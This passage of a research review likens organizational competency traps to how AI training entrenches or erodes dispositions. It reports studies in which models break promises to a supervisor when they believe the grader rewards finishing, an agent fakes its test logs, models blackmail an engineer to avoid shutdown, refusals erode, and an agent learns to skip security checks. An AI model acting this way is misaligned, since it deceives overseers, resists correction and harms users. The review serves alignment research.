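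The extra text was a harmless phrase, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls", which didn't make the original models more likely to help with harmful requests. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, repeated training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. With the control phrase "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level.

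Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed phrase with comments from a simulated user, who accepted refusals and often praised them. Compliance still rose, to as much as 64%.

They suspect that the phrase slightly changes how an answer begins and that each round builds on the change. Suppose a model starts one in 1,000 answers compliantly, and each update raises the odds by a tenth. After ten updates, it would start about one in 400 that way, a difference few tests would detect. After 73 updates the share would be half, and after 100 it would be 93%. This assumes that the phrase has the same effect at every update, but it illustrates how a tiny change per update could eventually reverse a disposition.

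This is drift, which is almost the opposite of lock-in. The models lost their original disposition, although nothing in the loop rewarded compliance. They didn't settle into the new one either. With enough further training, their answers degenerated into nonsense, such as repetitions of the phrase.

The effect grew with model size. Compliance fell slightly in a model with 0.6 billion weights and rose by 64 points in one with 32 billion. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the phrase may have a stronger effect on each update.

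However, the 97% figure comes from the most misaligned version that still wrote sensible answers, and the researchers tested only two families of models. Training on randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem. But when the researchers used answers from an already misaligned model to choose harmless requests that would cause it, compliance reached 83% in Qwen3 14B. A developer who trains on ordinary work is therefore unlikely to see anything this extreme, but can't assume that data are safe just because they look harmless.

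Without an outside standard, self-training can take the same model in very different directions. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model with 2 billion weights grade its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, then trained it on the grades. Sixty runs from the same starting model produced different personalities. Some of the trained models claimed human feelings, one expressed love for the universe, and another filled its answers with praise for their quality. The original model tended to give itself a 9, so accidental differences between grades may have decided which answers training reinforced. Zhong calls this a toy project, and much larger models might behave differently.

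### Traits that pass through clean data

A loop can also pass on a trait that nobody can find in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model was misaligned, copies trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

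This worked when both models started from the same or nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. A model that started from different weights stores its behaviour differently, so the same step may not have this effect.

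Successive versions of one model often share their starting weights, so removing every false report of passed tests from the training data might still leave the next version with some tendency to make them. But the effect isn't reliable. Africa and Mani tried to transmit an animal preference in 25 runs with open models and found clear transfer in fewer than a fifth.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions can pass on a fault more directly. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both its agents and its own method of improving them. They planted tasks involving websites that fail the usual identity check. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary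 tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

This comes close to lock-in, because a better state was available and the loop didn't reach it. Code that skips the check probably did just as well on the clean tasks, in which case removing the instruction would not have raised the score. Pu and colleagues also cite research in which agents became less safe as they accumulated ordinary experience, so safety can decline without planted tasks.

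### How rewards spread traits they don't target

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the score ignores, if the trait often appears in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track this with an equation that the biologist George Price derived for natural selection. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, the change in its average level $T$ after one update is

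$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how much of the trait an answer shows, and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. If 30% of answers flatter the user and an update makes those answers 10% more likely on average, the share of flattering answers rises by 3 points, to 33%. This happens whether or not anyone meant to reward flattery.

The equation also implies that selection on a trait stops when every answer has it or none does, because $s$ then doesn't vary and the covariance is zero, whatever the score rewards.

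Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model didn't learn to follow them. When they were right half the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs produced such a model.

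Although Soubki and colleagues don't describe it this way, the result looks much like a competency trap. Copying suggestions that are right 75% of the time earns reward immediately, while doing the arithmetic earns more only after practice. The model could learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% when trained without suggestions. A model that always copies gets only 75% of its training questions right, so copying is the worse routine even by the measured score. Runs with the same settings ended differently, which suggests that early chance matters. However, each run lasted only 100 updates, and longer training might have led the models to switch to arithmetic.

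Soubki and colleagues also measured patterns of activity inside a larger model as it learned to solve word problems. Patterns initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers weakened, mostly within the first five of 20 updates. The initial association was a fair guide to whether a pattern would strengthen or weaken, but it didn't determine by how much, because the association changes during training and the equation can't predict that change.

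### Siding with the grader

A capable model can learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

To separate the two motives, the researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave every copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

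| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended more on the grader than the early version's did. It was not simply more dishonest, since it kept more promises than the early version when it thought the grader wanted honesty. Correcting the score could therefore improve such a model's behaviour without removing the disposition, which might reappear wherever the model expects no grader or a careless one. A low $p_n$ on tests that resemble training would then be misleading.

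The trend appeared in only some of the tests and may not hold for every model. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

The growth of reward-seeking is compatible with the falls in reward hacking after consistency training. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward hacking is a behavior, whereas reward-seeking is a motive. A model that refrains from rigging a software test only because it expects the grader to notice would be reward-seeking without reward hacking.

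Reward-seeking may spread because it works almost everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test explanations like this one. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well, and every success multiplies the odds of using a strategy by 1.1. In 100 updates spread evenly over the tasks, each trick gets ten boosts, and its odds grow about 2.6-fold. Asking what the grader wants is a strategy that works on every task, so if practice carries over between tasks, it gets all 100 boosts and its odds grow almost 14,000-fold. It could start out a thousand times rarer than any of the tricks and still overtake them.

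If this is right, varied training could strengthen one general motive behind all of a model's methods, even as it helps keep those methods from narrowing. The motive need not be bad. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to areas outside the training and persisted when testers tried to undermine them.

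### Which dispositions grew, and what predicts it

| Disposition | Kind of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | One round of consistency training | Mostly suppressed |
| Reward hacking | One round of consistency training | Mostly suppressed in smaller models, amplified in the largest |
| Sycophancy | One round of consistency training | Mostly amplified, except after instruction tuning |
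| Refusing harmful requests | Repeated self-distillation with a harmless phrase | Eroded |
| Following a user's suggestion | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | Amplified in some runs if suggestions were often right |
| Siding with the grader | Reinforcement learning without safety training | Amplified in o3, not in Olmo 3 |
| Skipping a security check | An agent rewriting its own instructions | Survived later rounds |

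The best-supported predictor of entrenchment is whether the disposition tends to appear in the answers that training reinforces. This follows mathematically for selection, and it fits the arithmetic experiment well. It did not explain most of the effects of consistency training, where the scores were nearly unrelated to the faults and training on self-generated answers mattered more. Stability is a plausible second predictor, but nobody has measured it independently enough to predict which faults will survive.

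These results give limited support to either of the original predictions. Christiano's argument remains largely untested, because none of the loops relied on a model that recognized its own fault and tried to remove it. The erosion of refusals is evidence against assuming that a model that behaves well at the start will continue to do so through repeated self-training. The suggestion-following models and the inherited security instruction most resemble lock-in, and in both cases the loop gave the model little reason or opportunity to practise the alternative. A stronger test would start several copies of a model with different rates of the same fault, run the loop for many rounds, and check whether the rates converge.

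## Which interventions have freed organizations?

Managers can give staff a reason and an opportunity to practise the alternative, both of which the self-training loops lacked. They can set up a separate unit, bring in new people, change what counts as success, or order staff to stop using the old routine. Whichever they choose, results usually get worse before they improve, and many changes end before results recover.

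### Why managers give up halfway

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, compared two improvement programmes in an American carmaker's electronic components division. The same executive led both. In the factories, the average time to make a product fell from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other programme aimed to raise product development output by 50% in two years but missed most of its objectives. None of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially influenced their work.

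Staff who fall short of a target can work harder, repair defective products, or look for the causes of the defects. Removing the causes brings the largest gains in the long run, but it takes time away from production and often means stopping a machine. Halving defects often takes less than a year for a simple process, such as a machine tool, but can take several years in product development. The executive in charge of the development programme imagined a general manager telling the company's president that profits were down because of a design process that would not be fully in use for five years.

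As in Rahmandad's maintenance example, cutting improvement work can seem harmless for a long time. Suppose a factory has 100 faults in its machines and procedures, ten new ones appear each month, and the staff fix 20. If the manager cuts improvement work so that they fix only 14, output rises because people spend more time producing, and the number of faults still falls. If the manager cuts further, to eight fixes a month, faults start to accumulate. By the time the damage shows in the output, so much else will have changed that few people will connect it with the cuts.

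Repenning and Sterman found that managers also misread the cause of low output. A manager who thinks the staff are lazy puts pressure on them, and output rises, partly because they have quietly dropped maintenance and training. The manager takes this as proof that they needed a push, and pushes again when output later falls. When one project manager fell behind, his boss made him phone in a report every hour. The team, which had already been working around the clock, soon solved the problem, and this confirmed the boss's belief in pressure.

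The factory programme cut production time at the pilot plant by more than half in the first year. The engineers saw no such quick results. They had to learn new design software while meeting their old deadlines, at first on computers too weak to run it. They were supposed to save time by reusing designs from a shared library, but the library was almost empty during the first project. They abandoned most of the new method to launch on time, and senior managers blamed their lack of discipline.

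Repenning and Sterman chose these programmes because one had succeeded dramatically and the other had not, and they interviewed people after both were over. Their study explains how a dip can end a useful change, but it can't show how often this happens. They also cite research in which firms with serious quality programmes outperformed their competitors, although fewer than a tenth of the Fortune 1000 had a well-developed one.

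### A unit of its own

A separate unit can learn a new routine without the initial drop in performance affecting the main business. Its staff can practise for months without anyone comparing their daily results with those of the old routine.

In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units. They counted an attempt as successful if the new product did well commercially or the firm applied what it had learned.

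| How the company organized the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Within the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit without ties to senior management | 4 | None |
| Independent unit tied into senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. But a company that gives a project its own staff and its leader access to senior managers has probably also decided to spend money on it, which could explain some of the gap. Projects that changed structure partway offer a better comparison, because the company and the idea stayed the same. Eight moved to an independent unit with senior backing, and seven of them then did substantially better. Three moved the other way, and two of those did substantially worse. Managers tend to reorganize projects that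 are going badly, so some of the seven might have recovered anyway, though this wouldn't explain the two declines.

USA Today first tried complete separation. In 1995 its president, Tom Curley, put an online news service on a different floor with staff from outside the paper. It made a small profit but grew slowly, because the print executives saw it as a competitor and kept most of the money. In 2000 Curley replaced its leader with someone who favored closer cooperation. The online staff remained separate, but the heads of print, online and television met daily to share stories, and all executives earned bonuses based on common targets. Curley also dismissed 40% of the executive team. When the internet boom collapsed and other papers' profits plunged, USA Today made $60 million.

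In 1991 the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision started six independent development projects and cancelled dozens of small ones on conventional lenses to fund them. Annual sales grew from about $300 million to more than $1 billion in ten years. If the six projects had failed, the company would have had neither new products nor the improvements to conventional lenses it gave up.

O'Reilly and Tushman found an exception when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. In those cases, projects in the ordinary departments did as well as independent units with senior backing. This matters for competency traps because escaping one usually requires a replacement. If an office gives a better program to a separate team, only that team gets practice with it. Performance will still dip when the others switch, unless the office replaces them or keeps both programs. Levinthal and March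 add that new venture units often produce "a variety of uncoordinated exploitation", with each unit refining its own routine.

### Threat and money

A crisis can persuade managers to fund something new, but it can also make them cling to familiar ways of working. Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) studied newspapers as readers and advertisers began to move online. It distinguished two kinds of rigidity, failing to change where money goes and failing to change the routines that use it. Newspapers that saw the internet as a threat invested in it, but their managers also centralized authority, experimented less, and treated the website as a version of the printed paper.

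Gilbert found that a separate unit could ease this conflict. Head office could still see a threat and supply money, while people in the unit saw an opportunity and tried new things. In *Change in the presence of residual fit*, Gilbert (2006) followed one newspaper organization over time and found that both views could coexist when its subunits were separate.

*Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2020), a replication covering German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, supported only part of this. According to ESCP's summary of the study, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the prospect of a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt moderately in control. The prospect of a gain could also lead them to commit money, if they felt in control. So a sense of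 threat is neither necessary nor always sufficient, and a manager who exaggerates a danger to prompt action may make people feel helpless instead. The new cases did support the idea that a separate unit encourages experiments.

### Larger samples

Management researchers call an organization ambidextrous if it explores and exploits at the same time. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations. Separate units for exploring and exploiting helped firms of all sizes balance the two, especially in high-technology industries. Service firms did better without them, perhaps because the same employees both develop a service and deliver it.

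The evidence that balance improves performance is less consistent. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues, found that the relationship depended heavily on the industry and on how researchers measured it. Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, put the meta-analysis's overall correlation at 0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in performance between firms. Yet *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014), which combined 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms, reports strong effects.

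Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. Some researchers subtract a firm's exploitation score from its exploration score and call a small difference balance. By that measure, a firm that scores 6 on both is as balanced as one that scores 2 on both. Others add or multiply the scores. Kerry and DeSimone's synthesis of 50 studies found that what exploration and exploitation contribute jointly explains more of a firm's performance than what either contributes alone. Estimating the two effects separately counted 37.6% of the explained differences in performance twice.

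Junni and colleagues also found stronger effects in studies that relied on people's opinions of performance. A manager who thinks the firm is both inventive and efficient is likely to think it successful too. Most of the studies used data from a single point in time, so they can't separate the benefits of exploration from the tendency of profitable firms to spend more on it.

### New leaders

Newcomers have little skill in the old routine to lose and no past decisions to defend. The best evidence that this matters comes from decisions to stop doing something. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted later write-offs of bad loans (*Escalation at the Credit Window*, 1997). Michael Weisbach found that firms were more likely to sell unprofitable acquisitions around the time the chief executive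 changed, even when the old one had simply retired (*CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, 1995). Boards dismissing people for bad acquisitions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Selling a failed acquisition, however, is easier than learning a new routine. The carmaker's executive came from a leading electronics firm, and his fresh view of the factories helped transform them. He then failed to change product development, where the dip in performance lasted longer and the results were harder to see.

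Firms may not have to replace their chief executive. Beverly Virany, Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli studied minicomputer makers in *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments* (1992). Most firms that adapted changed their strategy, executive team and chief executive together. Firms did better in the long run with a rarer approach, in which the chief executive stayed but changed the strategy and much of the team. Curley did roughly this at USA Today. Keeping the chief executive preserves knowledge of the business, but it helps only if that person can recognize the problem. Replacing other people can also hurt a firm. Baron and his colleagues found that young technology firms lost long-serving staff when they changed their employment models.

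### An old workforce with new routines

In 1982 General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, which had a reputation for absenteeism, poor quality and labour disputes. Two years later the plant reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. Around 85% of its first production workers had worked at the old plant, according to Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). Toyota sent hundreds of team and group leaders to Japan for training, organized the workers in small teams, and expected them to stop the line when they found a problem.

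*The Machine That Changed the World*, by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos (1990), compares NUMMI with two other plants in 1987:

| Plant | Hours to assemble a car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

NUMMI is strong evidence that the old workers had been capable of better work. It is weaker evidence about which change helped, because the managers, the training, the union contract and the design of the car had all changed, and the workers had already seen their plant close once. The closure also removed two obstacles that most organizations face. Nobody could go back to the old routine, and the plant had no output to lose while people learned the new one, though General Motors had already lost two years of production there.

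The rest of General Motors learned slowly. The company sent managers to work at NUMMI, but the first to return lacked the authority to introduce its system and were scattered among plants where few colleagues had seen it. Workers and managers at the Van Nuys plant, also in California, resisted an attempt to copy parts of the system there. Andrew Inkpen's *Learning through Alliances* (2005) describes how the company eventually spread the lessons by moving groups of experienced people and building a common production system, but this took more than a decade, during which its other plants still had to deliver cars every day.

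### Changing what counts as success

An organization that sets its target from its own past results rarely falls far below it, because the target moves with performance. Levinthal and March expect this to favour exploitation. If organizations instead compare themselves with the best performers, most will fall short and take more risks. Levinthal and March also suggest that false feedback about the value of exploration could break a competency trap, since people would persist with a new routine despite poor early results, though they would also persist with a bad routine.

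Henrich Greve tested part of this theory on American radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). He compared each station's audience share with its own past share and with the shares of similar stations. The better a station did by these comparisons, the less likely it was to make risky changes to its programming. In a 2003 study, he found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research and development when their returns fell below their aspiration level. Both studies are good tests of whether failure triggers search, because they follow many firms over time. But Greve's firms fell below their targets by performing badly, and a manager who raises the target of a successful firm may get a different response. The participants in Audia's business simulation set higher goals and still kept their old strategy.

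The executive at the carmaker changed the performance measure. Factory supervisors had been accountable for the number of units each worker produced per day, so they kept every machine busy and kept stocks of half-finished parts around it so that a breakdown elsewhere would not stop it. A supervisor with a target of 200 units would pack exactly 200. When materials managers tried to reduce the stocks, machines ran out of parts and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

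The executive instead asked how long a product spent in the factory and how much of that time anyone was adding something to it. For one product, it was about two hours out of 18 days, or 0.5%. Cutting an operation from 20 seconds to ten had counted as a large improvement under the old measure, but it hardly affected the new one, and the weeks that parts spent waiting became the obvious problem. The change needed only a small central staff and, later, two-day classes for most of the engineers and supervisors. It freed so much floor space that the company no longer needed two of five planned factories.

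### How Intel left memory chips

Intel began as a maker of memory chips, and many of its managers still thought of it that way long after Japanese firms had taken most of the market. Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) traces how Intel left the business. Its share of the market for DRAM, its main type of memory chip, fell from 83% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984. Intel's production planners allocated factory capacity by a rule that favoured products with the highest profit margin per silicon wafer. As margins on memory fell, the rule shifted capacity to microprocessors, month by month. By the time top management decided to leave memory in 1985, only one of Intel's eight plants was still making DRAM.

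The rule worked because it did not depend on what kind of company Intel's leaders believed it was. They had no similar rule for research, and Intel kept spending heavily on developing memory chips that it would hardly sell. A single case, reconstructed afterwards, can't show how often such rules lead firms to leave businesses they should have kept.

Intel was not in a competency trap by the strict definition when the rule took effect, because microprocessors already earned more per wafer than memory. A rule based on current margins can free an organization from loyalty to a failing business, but it would worsen a trap caused by lack of practice with a new routine, because it would give all the capacity to the old one.

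### Alternating between structures

An organization can also explore for a while and then exploit, instead of running two units side by side. Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal simulated one way to do this in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), using firms with interdependent internal decisions. A firm that considers only a few changes at a time can get stuck when every small change would make the whole firm perform worse. Dividing it temporarily helps, because each division adopts changes that suit itself, even at the other's expense.

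Suppose that a firm sells a standard product made in long production runs:

| Product | Factory set up for | Sales division earns | Factory earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Long runs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Custom | Long runs | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Standard | Short runs | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Custom | Short runs | 7 | 7 | 14 |

A head office that weighs one change at a time will reject both custom products and short runs, since either change alone lowers the total from 10 to 8. If the sales division can decide for itself, it moves to custom products and earns 7 instead of 5. The factory's earnings drop to 1, so it switches to short runs, and the total rises to 14. In Siggelkow and Levinthal's simulation, firms with many such links between divisions did best in the long run if they divided temporarily and then reunited. In firms that stayed divided, the divisions kept upsetting each other's arrangements.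 Temporary division lowers the total before raising it, as in the table, so a head office that checked the total every month might end the experiment just before earnings rose.

Peter Boumgarden, Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger looked for this pattern in real firms in *Sailing into the Wind* (2012). Hewlett-Packard had moved between centralized and decentralized structures several times over the decades. They argue that such swings let a firm reach higher levels of both exploration and exploitation than a permanent compromise would, because habits and contacts from one period last into the next. Their other case was USA Today, which they interpret as first separating its online business and later integrating it. O'Reilly and Tushman use the same newspaper as a model of exploring and exploiting at the same time.

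Both readings fit the events up to 2004, so this one success is little help in choosing between the theories. In late 2005 USA Today announced that it would merge its print and online newsrooms, which fits alternation somewhat better. But performance dips with every reorganization, and nobody can observe how Hewlett-Packard would have done with fewer.

### Forgetting and reopening

Making people forget an old routine might help when practice with it keeps them from trying a new one. Paul Nystrom and William Starbuck argued in *To Avoid Organizational Crises, Unlearn* (1984) that firms in trouble must discard old beliefs before they can learn new ones, and that the quickest way is often to remove the top managers who hold them. They based this mainly on case studies of such firms. Levinthal and March describe a milder version, in which an organization explores because it fails to remember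 or apply its past lessons. They expect most of the resulting experiments to be foolish and only an occasional one to lead to something new.

Forgetting an old routine makes the loss from switching look smaller but doesn't reduce it. In the earlier example, routine A yields 10 when fully practised, and an organization that switches to B loses about 20 before B overtakes A. If the staff forgot enough of A for it to yield only 6, the apparent loss would shrink to about 2. B would still need just as much practice to yield 10, and the organization would have lost a working alternative to fall back on if B turned out badly. Discarding beliefs makes more sense when they are false, for example when managers are wrongly sure that their staff are lazy.

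Tyre and Orlikowski found that users largely stop modifying a new technology soon after it arrives. They advise managers to create later periods in which people examine it again, which interrupts habits without discarding the old skill. A firm might set aside a week every six months for users to list the workarounds they have come to accept. It would lose that week's output, but the loss is predictable and the old routine remains available. Tyre and Orlikowski observed that change came in bursts, which makes their advice plausible, though people may take a scheduled review less seriously than a breakdown.

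A strike in February 2014 closed many but not all London Underground stations, so some commuters had to find another route while others could travel as usual. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems compared the two groups in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017) to measure the effect of the interruption. About 5% of the affected commuters kept their new route after the strike. They had travelled the same way for months or years without finding a route they preferred. However, a commuter can judge a new route in a day or two, while a new production routine might look bad for months.

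### Tests with a comparison group

Most of these cases became known because they turned out well, so survivorship bias affects them too. Comparisons such as O'Reilly and Tushman's are better, but companies still chose which projects to back. To measure what an intervention does, researchers need to assign it at random.

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017) describes an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. David Atkin and colleagues invented a cutting tool that wasted less artificial leather and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it. The researchers suspected that the workers who cut the material were the obstacle. Firms paid them by the piece, and the new tool slowed them down at first, so they earned less at first while the owner kept the savings. Some of them misled the owner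 about the tool's value.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose some of these firms at random and offered one cutter and one printer in each about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they had mastered the tool. These firms were significantly more likely to adopt it than the others, though the payment was tiny compared with what a firm could save. This is unusually direct evidence that firms can keep an inferior routine when switching would pay, and that compensating the people who lose out during the change can help firms switch. The evidence is limited to one simple tool in small and medium-sized workshops, where the benefit was easy to demonstrate.

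Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested a broader change in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by giving a random group of Indian textile plants several months of free consulting on practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stocks. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. Many owners had not adopted the practices earlier because they doubted the practices would be profitable. The consultants supplied both knowledge and the extra labour a firm needs when a change temporarily lowers performance, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

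When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the comparison plants. The firms most often explained that managers had left and that directors had too little time. Turnover among managers, which helped the California banks write off bad loans, led these plants to lose some of their better routines.

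## What would these interventions be in AI training, and do they work?

Most interventions that have helped organizations have a rough counterpart in AI training. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts on misaligned dispositions, others only on skills such as maths, and several not at all.

| In an organization | Nearest counterpart in AI training | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
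| Choosing routines while the firm is young | Documents about good conduct, before fine-tuning | Models in a fictional blackmail scenario | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%; in another experiment, a few conflicting examples undid such training |
| A separate unit | An archive of alternative agents | Coding agents that rewrite their own software | Scores rose, but one agent faked its test logs |
| New members or leaders | Resetting part of a network | Maths and agent tasks after too much fine-tuning | The model could learn again; effect on misalignment untested |
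| Returning to an earlier way of working | Restarting from an older checkpoint | None on a misaligned disposition | Untested |
| Closing a plant and reopening it | Training a successor from fresh data | None with a misaligned predecessor | Untested |
| A new measure of success | A judge with different weights | A separate reward model choosing the training answers | Sycophancy fell in two of 20 runs |
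| Scheduled reviews | Drift limits and checks between versions | Repeated self-revision on 189 tasks | Average drift stayed within the limit, but 170 violations of truthfulness rules occurred |
| Paying staff while they learn a new routine | Rewarding honest reports until the model is good at them | None | Untested |
| Consultants or improvement staff | AI agents that do alignment research | Ten faults in small models | All ten became less common; persistence through later training untested |

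Whether a remedy can work depends on how the disposition affects the score. When the coding model falsely reports that tests passed, this may lower its score in the long run, have no effect on it, or raise it.

### Acting before the habit forms

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers continue pretraining on documents they have chosen. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used it to teach Claude models Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They tested the models in a fictional scenario where an AI that is about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. Training on documents about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

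Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to the test reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the test-like scenarios, needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text, and improved behaviour more widely. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

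The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training pushed in the same direction by rewarding harmless conduct. In OpenAI's experiment, where reinforcement learning rewarded only maths, code and similar reasoning, most of the effect of midtraining disappeared. Baines and colleagues got a similar result with their fictional shipping dispatcher. The midtrained model's advantage over a control in following the charter was 34% after fine-tuning on examples that fitted both the charter and profit, but 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning. When they let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

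Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning leaves out. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the seven rules in their charter. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing an AI following them. Developers therefore can't count on a general statement of principles to cover conduct they never demonstrate.

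Inoculation midtraining tries to confine bad conduct to situations marked by an invented word. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving dangerous advice when their instructions contained the word, then tested them without it. An ordinary model almost always became misaligned, while one midtrained on a broad mixture of documents rarely misbehaved in any run. Ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one run, but it worked better than midtraining when training also rewarded following formatting instructions.

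The method is also hard to tune. It worked in a model with 120 billion weights, but not consistently in one with 30 billion, and results were mixed in one with 550 billion. In supervised fine-tuning, increasing the special documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised broad misalignment from 19% to 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough repetition, the examples of bad behavior become more prominent than the condition attached to them.

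If false reports lower a model's score in the long run, early training could prevent the trap, as long as it makes the model good at honest reporting. Training on documents that praise honesty may not be enough, since finding failures takes practice. If false reports don't affect the score, early training can set a favourable starting mix of honest and false reports, though unrelated training may still erode it. If false reports raise the score, the effects of early training have to last through later rounds that each reward false reports. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it.

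### Resetting part of a network

Research on resets began with smaller networks that learned games and robot control. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned too much from their earliest experience and then learned poorly from later experience. Its remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random starting values. The agent kept its stored experience and relearned from it, usually with better results. Later methods, including Continual Backprop and ReDo, reset only neurons that were inactive or contributed little. *AltNet* (2025) points out that performance can drop sharply after a full reset if the untrained network still has to act, much as a plant's output falls while its workers learn a new system.

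These methods treat loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. An organization in a competency trap could learn the better routine by practising it, but a network that has lost plasticity may learn poorly even with further training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that making a language model larger delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

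Resetting a whole language model discards too much of what it has learned. In *FIRE* (2026), models restarted from random weights could not outperform models that continued pretraining, even though the continued models had lost some plasticity.

A partial reset is more promising. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on maths for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The model trained for 32 passes had a slightly higher success rate on a single attempt (15.8% versus 15.2%) but lower policy entropy (0.024 versus 0.184), and reinforcement learning then improved it less than the other model. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the higher current score would have picked the one with less potential to improve, as an organization does when it keeps routine A.

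To restore the model's ability to learn, Liu, Liu and colleagues blended its weights with those of the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

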